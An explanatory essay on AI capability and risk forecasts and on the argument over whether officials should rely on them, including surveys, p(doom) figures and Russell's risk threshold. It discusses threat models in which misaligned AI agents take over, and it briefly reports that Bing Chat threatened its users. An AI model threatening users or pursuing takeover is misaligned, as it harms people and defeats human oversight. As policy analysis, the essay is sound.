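# How AI forecasts are used and misused in law and policy

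## How AI forecasts are made and where they enter law and policy

An AI forecast is a claim about what artificial intelligence will be able to do by some date, or about how those abilities will affect people. Researchers have collected such forecasts for half a century. In the early 1970s the British computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 colleagues in Britain and the United States when computers would show adult human-level intelligence, and how great the risk was that intelligent machines would one day take over human affairs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered the second question called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

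Forecasts like these now appear in lawsuits, bills, legislative hearings and campaigns. The people who quote them seldom helped make them, and often want a number to support a claim the forecasters never examined. To judge such a use, a reader needs to know how the forecasters arrived at the number, what they were forecasting, and how closely anyone in that setting checks it.

### Five kinds of forecast

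Surveys of researchers are a form of expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities or dates when direct data are lacking. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. ESPAI uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2023 survey's median date for HLMI was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

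The survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 was smaller, and its results are easier to break down by group. They wrote to 549 people in four groups and received 170 responses (31 percent). The response rate was 65 percent among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely a machine with human-level ability across most kinds of work) that the two had hosted or organized, and 10 percent among members of a Greek association of AI researchers. On average, the conference group gave a 24 percent chance that HLMI would end in existential catastrophe, and the Greek group gave 6 percent. The overall figure of 18 percent therefore depends a good deal on who responded.

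They also asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of existing. They defined HLMI as a machine that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, an easier target than ESPAI's. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081, so an advocate could accurately quote either year. The mean was later because a few people chose dates centuries away, while nobody could choose a year before 2012. Both figures exclude the seven people who ticked "never."

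The question opened with an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so every answer was a conditional forecast, a forecast of what will happen if some condition holds. A respondent who thought a long war or a ban on research was quite likely could still have answered 2040.

A well-run survey is good evidence of what researchers in a field believe at one moment and how widely they disagree, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Sarma and colleagues point out that researchers have no track record on AGI in particular, and that people optimistic about AI may be more likely to enter the field and so to be surveyed.

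A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to track, month by month, the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, technologists, the general public and superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question about AI's impact by 2040 that they had first answered nine months earlier. The experts' average rose by 0.2 on a ten-level scale. Because the same people answered both times, the rise cannot come from a change in who took part, as it can when two surveys have different respondents.

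Panel surveys can also ask about the near future, so that the forecasts can soon be checked. In the same wave, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 an AI model would complete software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. Before the survey closed, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already measured one at 3.1 hours.

In the panel's AGI forecast, panelists gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expected this if it happened. Each person's answers form a probability distribution, which spreads their confidence over the possible outcomes. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Someone with exactly those views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 ×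 0.5, or 40 percent, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the forecast.

The question was also about what the panel would one day agree on, so answering it meant forecasting opinion as much as AI. A similar framing in an early LEAP question led the Forecasting Research Institute to make an error in its own write-up. Commenters on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for revising the text after critics objected.

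To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster measures something repeatedly and extends the line. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a little more than a threefold rise per year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes extending that line in January 2026 from a model with a horizon of about five hours. The trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she guessed 24 in case growth had sped up. Like all trend extrapolations, both figures are conditional forecasts. They assume that whatever drove the growth continues, which people who quote trend lines rarely mention.

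Anyone with the data can recheck a trend, which is its great advantage over opinion. But a trend's starting point can be uncertain. By March Cotra was citing an estimate of about 12 hours for a newer model, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was that wide because the test contained too few long tasks to tell strong models apart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Tenfold increases in task length also aren't all equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the move from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the move from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

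Test tasks also differ from jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80 percent success, the inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' own figures. Some of that gap may come from measuring two different things, but a lawyer who quotes a time horizon as a fact about office work has to account for it.

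Scenarios are narratives that describe one possible future in detail. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and *AI 2040: Plan A* in 2026. In the newer scenario, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would have come in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", so it would be a mistake to cite 2040 as the group's forecast. Scenarios are useful for seeing how one event might lead to another and where a government could step in. Added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely to come true, because more things have to happen.

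The same group also publishes dated forecasts. In August 2026, its members admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they had not been clear whether their dates meant when AI milestones would actually arrive or when they would arrive if work went as fast as technically feasible. They chose the second meaning. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A legislator can fairly cite that as a view of what happens without a slowdown law, but not as a guide to the effects of passing one.

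Their largest piece of evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, the AI company under review, had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace every step from the data to the forecast date.

The last kind of forecast is a probability that one person states, usually in an interview. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several under the shorthand p(doom), a person's best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said 10 to 20 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 percent. Some speakers mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss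 of control over society, so an average of their numbers would have no clear meaning. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". The figures are still evidence of what the speaker believed or was willing to say in public, which can matter a good deal in a dispute over what a company's leaders knew.

### Capability, adoption, jobs and catastrophe

Arguments about AI policy often use a forecast of one thing to support a conclusion about another. A capability forecast concerns what a system can do, perhaps only inside the company that built it. Adoption happens when firms and households use the system. Job loss also depends on factors such as wages, demand and law, and catastrophe depends on other factors. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish capability, deployment and societal transformation, and note that a researcher who predicts AGI by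 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right.

The time between the stages has varied historically. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months of launch, but a count of users doesn't show whether output or employment changed.

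Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easily confused with forecasts of its adoption. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the median date for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, was 2116. That is 69 years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A careful RAND review by Sarma and colleagues explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But ESPAI defines FAOL by what machines could do, whether or not any employer adopts them. Neither date forecasts how many people will be out of work.

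The meaning of a catastrophe forecast depends on how it defines catastrophe and what it assumes about AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow, and at 10 percent if AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Neither figure is a forecast of extinction or an estimate of overall risk, which would depend on how likely rapid progress is. For example, if only those two scenarios were possible and the rapid one had a one-in-four chance, the overall risk would be 4 percent.

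The panel also gave far higher probabilities to much smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. A headline reading "experts see 62 percent chance of AI disaster" would accurately report that forecast but badly mislead readers about the chance of human survival.

### Where forecasts enter, and who checks them

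AI forecasts most often enter law and policy in four places, each with different rules for checking them. The rules below are from United States federal law, and the states have their own versions.

A complaint is the document that opens a civil lawsuit, and a plaintiff may quote any forecast in it. The lawyer who signs it vouches that its factual claims have support or probably will after investigation. If the defendant asks the judge to dismiss the case, the judge generally takes the alleged facts as true and decides whether they amount to a plausible legal claim. Nobody has tested the forecast at that point, so readers can't judge whether a 10 percent risk estimate is sound from a news report that a lawsuit "cites" it.

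At trial, the judge decides what evidence to admit. An article or survey report is hearsay if a party offers it to prove that what it says is true, because it is a statement made outside court. The judge will exclude it unless an exception applies. An expert witness who wants to present a forecast must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and Daubert, a 1993 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to admit only reliable and relevant expert testimony. The other side can then cross-examine the expert.

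Legislatures do almost no screening of forecasts. A statute often opens with findings, which list the facts and reasons its sponsors rely on. Sponsors can take these from a survey, a scenario or a witness's remark at a hearing without following any rules of evidence. Courts uphold most economic regulation if they can conceive of a rational basis for it, though they look harder at laws that restrict speech or burden certain other constitutional rights. A weak forecast can therefore end up in a statute's text, and later readers may think it was more settled than it was.

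When a federal agency writes a regulation, it builds a record of studies, public comments and its own reasoning. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can strike the regulation down as "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a reasoned explanation, and they usually allow it some latitude on predictions within its expertise. An agency that relied on Müller and Bostrom's median of 2040 would not have to prove the date correct, but it would risk losing in court if a commenter had pointed out the mean of 2081 and the assumption that science would continue undisrupted, and the agency had ignored both.

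### Three positions on the weight of forecasts

Some people think forecast numbers deserve no weight in law and policy because nobody can show that a probability for an unprecedented event is accurate. Others would give them some weight because governments have to act before they know what will happen, and ignoring forecasts also means relying on assumptions about the future. Sarma and colleagues lean this way, advising officials to use forecasts to build scenarios to prepare for, rather than as dates to plan around. Still others would accept only forecasts that meet some standard, such as having a record of accuracy on similar questions or using a method that outsiders can check.

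They part on these questions:

- Does a probability for something that has never happened measure anything beyond the speaker's confidence?
- How far do the numbers move with the wording of a question and the choice of people who answer it?
- How accurate have AI forecasts been so far, and does success on questions that come due within months carry over to questions decades away?
- Do findings keep their meaning as advocates, journalists and officials cite one another?
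- Can judges and legislators tell a sound forecast from an unsound one?
- Would clearer reporting by forecasters prevent most of the misuse, or would people quote the bare number anyway?

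## The argument for keeping forecast numbers out of law and policy

The fullest defense of giving forecast numbers no weight is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They object to governments using estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, though not to researchers making the estimates or companies using them, because governments can limit people's freedom. They argue that in a liberal democracy the state shouldn't do that based on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so an official who relies on a probability must be able to explain where it came from.

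A government that stopped companies from releasing AI models anyone can download would be asking developers and users to give up something valuable. Telling them that experts see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would not explain why they should. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask to see the evidence.

They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only by appealing to the frequency of similar past events, a theory, or personal judgment. They argue that none of the three justifies estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

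### Past frequencies

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. Those drivers form a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to calculate a frequency. Choosing the class always requires judgment, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. For extinction by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone judge the main unknowns, which are whether companies will build superintelligence and whether they will lose control of it.

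Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, answered this argument in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She points out that nuclear escalation has no clear reference class either, and people still have to think about it. She cites James Acton, who compared forecasting nuclear use today to predicting the 2024 American election from those held before the rules changed in 1804. Acton still thought it was worth trying, because it makes people ask which events would raise the odds.

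Hickman's other example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. While commentators contradicted one another, the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. Officials could have used those numbers, but countries have invaded their neighbors many times, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that trained forecasters do well in geopolitics. Acton's nuclear case is harder for their argument. They concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree but don't say how unusual an event must be before its probability becomes unusable.

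### Theory

A good theory can give a probability for an event nobody has seen. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can extend the relationship between size and frequency to impacts large enough to threaten civilization. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide.

Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. Some forecasters estimate the computing power AGI would need by assuming it matches the human brain's, then making further assumptions about the brain. Even a correct estimate would leave open whether people could control AGI.

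Others break the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities. A commenter on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, gave a 95 percent chance that AGI arrives, then 65 percent that someone builds powerful AI agents before they become easy to control, 20 percent that efforts to align them with human goals fail, 50 percent that the misaligned agents can take over, and 15 percent that no well-behaved AI stops them. The product is a little under 1 percent. Doubling the 20 and 15 percent estimates would raise it to almost 4 percent, and nobody could show that the doubled estimates are wrong.

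In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* (2026), a blogger calculates the probability of an AI catastrophe from 11 claims. The first result, 37.5 percent, seemed far too high to the blogger, who applied several corrections and reached 3.38 percent. A year later the figure was 17.42 percent. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) classifies the scenarios more systematically. A classification can help two people find the step on which they disagree, but someone still has to supply a number for each step.

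### Personal judgment

Without frequencies or a theory, forecasters fall back on what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The two cite as their main evidence the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change one another's minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. A quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero.

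Few participants changed their minds. Their written reasons included no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. In one story, an AI cooled the planet because computers run better in the cold. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the reasons were much like anyone else's speculation.

Hickman expects such disagreement, since people have different information and worldviews. She also rejects the complaint that repeating the tournament might produce different numbers, because changes in the numbers show how people respond to new evidence. In her example, one person puts the extinction risk at one in a million and another at 10 percent. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1 percent chance, raises their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. The second, who had expected the attack,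 raises theirs to 10.2 percent.

The first person's figures are inconsistent. Anyone who gives the attack a 1 percent chance, and would put the extinction risk at one in a thousand if it happened, must already put that risk at no less than one in 100,000. Hickman could fairly say this supports her side, since nobody would have caught the mistake if both people had said "very unlikely".

The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief. But they had already written that they largely accept probabilities for unique events. They object to a government acting on a probability that nobody can justify.

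### Track records and rare events

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still ask to be trusted because of past accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that skill at forecasting one kind of event may not carry over to another. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted an alien landing, that record wouldn't lead anyone to take the prediction seriously.

They add a mathematical objection. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score or the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In a hypothetical case, forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does too, except that G says 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower than that. The true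 probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

F is the better forecaster, but G loses points only on the 1 percent of questions where the true probability is below G's floor, and only a few on each. If the floor is ε, G's average loss per question is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. Luck changes the scores by far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster's habit of overestimating rare risks.

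Those totals assume that F and G answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1 percent, and an organizer could ask only those. Contests could catch someone who habitually overestimates rare events, but they could not supply a thousand questions resembling extinction by AI. The objection that skill may not carry over is therefore the stronger one.

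Hickman argues that track records on short-range forecasts still help, because someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserves less trust when dismissing AI as hype. That is reasonable, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a good record on AI milestones is evidence about future milestones. But a forecaster could predict every AI test result correctly, and so show an understanding of how fast AI improves, without ever answering a question about whether people can keep control of it.

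### What officials do with the numbers

Averaging many estimates won't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the same self-selection among AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues describe, and think that people worried about extinction are also more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that anyone who wants to restrict freedom has to justify the number. That may be a fair rule for a debate about regulation, but the essay can't establish that the estimates are too high overall without considering both kinds of error.

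The estimates matter because an official may put them into a cost-benefit calculation, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1 percent risk could seem to justify stopping AI development. Most officials probably use the estimates more loosely. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent, a figure that Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for that label. They would prefer that people describe their fears in words instead of numbers.

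Hickman shows that words have the same problem, citing a survey in which 23 NATO officers read ordinary phrases about likelihood in very different ways. She adds that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast.

Skeptics can also quote Geoffrey Hinton, who followed his "wild guess" remark to CNN by calling such figures a "gut feeling", according to Axios. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports a session in which he gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years and said much the same about his own number. In 2024 he said that he personally put the existential threat above 50 percent, and that the figure of 10 to 20 percent took into account the opinions of people he knew.

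In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years were irresponsible and unscientific (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*, 2026). Huang sells the chips that AI companies depend on, so he has an interest in the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton replied in a Guardian interview that he wasn't predicting anything and used the number to show that the danger was serious. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10 percent chance of overturning.

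If that is all the number does, a plain warning would do as well. But Hinton had also told the BBC that although nobody knows how to estimate the chance of human extinction, 10 percent seemed reasonable and 1 percent would be silly, as 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). He has a view about the size of the risk but no method for measuring it, so a legislator can fairly cite him as an eminent scientist who thinks the danger is serious, but not for a measurement of it. His own call for action doesn't depend on a measurement either. He joined 400 scientists in asking for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

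### A similar conclusion from the other side

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models until it is safe to continue. She wants the kind of law that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose, but she too thinks people give forecasts too much attention, specifically timelines, which predict when AI will reach some level. She believes it has been clear for years that the risk is too high and too close, so a revised date shouldn't change what anyone does. In her experience, people who follow every revision abandon good projects for hasty ones, and publishing a date leads people to argue about the date. One critic replied that dated forecasts backed by evidence have persuaded officials to take AI seriously who would otherwise have focused on other issues.

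Elmore, like Narayanan and Kapoor, wants policies that still make sense if the forecast is wrong. A pause could make sense on any timeline, but only if the risk is high enough. Her argument therefore depends on the judgment that the danger is already too great, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say a government must justify such a contested belief.

### Which forecasts survive

Narayanan and Kapoor think officials can use forecasts of test results and economic effects, because such events happen often enough for a forecaster to build a track record, and because preparing for job losses takes less justification than banning a technology. They also want officials to check how a forecast question defines its terms. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by graduate exams in three subjects,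 so Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but said it meant little for policy.

Their test doesn't depend on whether a forecast is conditional. The LEAP panel's 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 assumes rapid AI progress, but that assumption covers only how capable AI becomes, so the estimate would still fail. A trend line that assumes continued growth could pass, because people will soon be able to check it against events. How far ahead a forecast looks matters less than whether anyone can check forecasts of that kind.

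Another objection, from a commenter at AI Snake Oil, is that a single extinction probability doesn't show how much a law would reduce the risk, which an official needs to know. For asteroids, one can estimate the danger if nobody acts and then the effect of acting. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Forecasters could estimate the risk with and without a given law, but those estimates would need the same justification as the single probability.

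Many laws are also unaffected by the argument, such as those on deepfakes or misinformation, which can be justified without a forecast of extinction. A legal scholar writing in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose only what they see as overly aggressive safety laws.

### Whether ignoring a number means assuming a low one

Narayanan and Kapoor end their 2024 essay by saying that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander objected in the comments at AI Snake Oil that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Hickman asked how much restrictions would increase the risk, and the essay contains no answer to either point.

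They replied at greater length in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a risk speculative if its true value might be zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth until more observations resolved the question. They say catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend, is speculative and nuclear war is not.

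The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the distinction. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of one before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. The paper also notes that in early March 2020, some people dismissed the possibility of a COVID pandemic because the forecast rested on unproven assumptions. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of treating deep uncertainty as proof of safety.

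Critics are right that the difference between AI and nuclear war is one of degree, but their accusation that Narayanan and Kapoor assume a low extinction risk is less fair. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend research on AI risks, early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which they expect to help however AI develops. Someone can support these without any view of the extinction risk. Refusing to require licenses for AI developers until somebody proves the danger needn't imply a low estimate either, just as a jury can acquit a defendant it thinks is probably guilty. But if the danger is real, the refusal has the same consequences as a low estimate would, and critics reply that every policy rests on some guess about the risk.

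But they also favor promoting competition and the open release of models, "cautiously" and for now, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would recommend this only if they thought an uncontrollable superintelligence was fairly unlikely, or far enough away for governments to change course. So on this policy, they are in effect assuming a low probability, even though they decline to use a number.

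*Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that a measure needs more justification if it acts on anticipated harms, burdens people who wouldn't cause the harm themselves, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It treats export controls on chips as a modest step, and testing before release under voluntary commitments as a fairly mild one.

They also argue that keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation would gain only a few months, because openly available models trail the best ones by no more than that. This is also a forecast, since it assumes the gap will stay small, but it is a kind they accept because anyone can measure the gap again next year.

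## The argument for using forecasts despite their uncertainty

Katja Grace, who has led all four ESPAI surveys, thinks every policy rests on a guess about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor's support for open release is an example. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys, Grace writes that a government choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it carefully is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, even if nobody states the guess. She would use a trustworthy quantitative model if one existed, but otherwise she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever has to decide.

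She calls the survey's numbers rough estimates, and says researchers often contradict themselves when a question is worded differently. She thinks the best response is often to study the problem urgently rather than to act on the exact figures. An official who puts a survey's 5 percent into a cost-benefit calculation is relying on that number more than the person who ran the survey would.

Her other argument depends even less on the accuracy of the forecasts. She uses them only to rebut the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be reassuring if it were true. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 of about 20,000 invited researchers took part, and the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Nearly all of them answered a question of this kind, so at least 1,300 researchers gave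 5 percent or more. Self-selection can distort the median, but it doesn't change that count. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, those 1,300 would make up more than 6 percent of the researchers invited.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of that, since they don't object to researchers reporting their worries. They disagree with Grace about the effect of publishing a guess as a statistic. She thinks the guess becomes easier to examine. They fear that it gains unearned authority, since it comes with a sample size and an official's private hunch does not.

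### Acting before the evidence is complete

Officials who distrust forecasts often ask for evidence of harm before acting. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he called for an approach grounded in "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this standard favors inaction because the available evidence is lopsided.

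The companies that a law would regulate hold much of the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and others give no warning. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

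The paper also compares recent calls for more evidence with older ones. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. Tobacco is an imperfect comparison because the doctor was resisting evidence that already existed. The US Surgeon General had reported a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer in men. With extinction by AI, people disagree about whether any evidence exists. The ozone layer is a closer match, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and people went looking for it because of the prediction. But the scientists based their prediction on chemistry, and Narayanan and Kapoor say AI lacks that sort of theory.

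Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and a required nutrition label is process regulation. The researchers concede that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced systems with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

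They explain why companies won't produce this evidence on their own. Lawyers warn companies against writing down the dangers of their products, since an opponent in a lawsuit may obtain the documents and show them to a jury. A company that has to document risks loses that excuse. They respond to the complaint that process rules lead to stricter ones by arguing that this would happen only if the new information persuaded officials.

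None of the 15 measures depends on an estimate of the probability of extinction, and several are also on Narayanan and Kapoor's list. The paper is a good argument against waiting, and under its approach forecasts have the modest role of suggesting what regulators should look for.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The report, whose writers worked with nominees from more than 30 countries, makes no policy recommendations. That is unsurprising given that Narayanan and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were both senior advisers, and Kapoor and Casper were both in the writing group.

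Bengio and colleagues describe ways of acting on partial evidence. A company can make an if-then commitment, promising in advance to add a particular safeguard if its models reach a particular ability. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers could take this precaution without anyone having to agree on how probable the danger was. For AI progress to 2030, Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, so that readers don't mistake one of them for the expected outcome.

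### Russell's threshold

Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook, compares what experts say about the risk of extinction with the risk people should tolerate. He was Elon Musk's expert witness in a lawsuit against OpenAI, and in a deposition on December 2, 2025, lawyers asked him whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on that risk. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he answered that the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and the like, and he put the acceptable level closer to 1 in 100 million per year. He added that nothing he had heard from company leaders and other experts suggested the real risk was anywhere near that low.

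Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, describes another way to reach the figure. Russell puts the tolerable chance of a nuclear meltdown at 1 in 10 million per year. Extinction is worse, so its limit should be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

With 8 billion people alive, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection* cites a similar estimate from 2010, when the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, put the remaining danger from asteroids of all sizes at the equivalent of fewer than 100 deaths a year. The limit is therefore reasonably consistent with the asteroid comparison.

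The other half of the argument is an estimate of the actual risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. That is about 1 percent a year, a million times Russell's limit. If the estimate were 10,000 times too high, the true risk would be 1 in a million per year, still 100 times the limit. Someone who thinks Hubinger's estimate is far too high could therefore still conclude that the risk exceeds the limit, which is all the argument needs to show.

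The margin shrinks with a lower starting estimate. The table spreads each forecast evenly over the period it covers.

| Forecast | Risk per year | Multiple of Russell's limit | Multiple if the forecast is 10,000 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: 10% within ten years | 1% | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| ESPAI 2023 median: 5% within 100 years, for extinction or similar disempowerment | 0.05% | 50,000 | 5 |
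| Superforecasters' median in 2022: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | 5,000 | 0.5 |

Even the superforecasters estimated a risk thousands of times above the limit. But if their estimate is also 10,000 times too high, the risk is acceptable by Russell's standard.

Russell's limit is also a judgment. American regulators have long used a looser goal for severe damage to a reactor's core, about 1 in 10,000 per year for each reactor. If Russell had started there and made extinction ten times less acceptable, his limit would have been 1 in 100,000, and a 1 percent risk would be only a thousand times higher. He could fairly answer that a factor of ten is much too small, since a meltdown may not kill anyone.

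### An estimate with no basis

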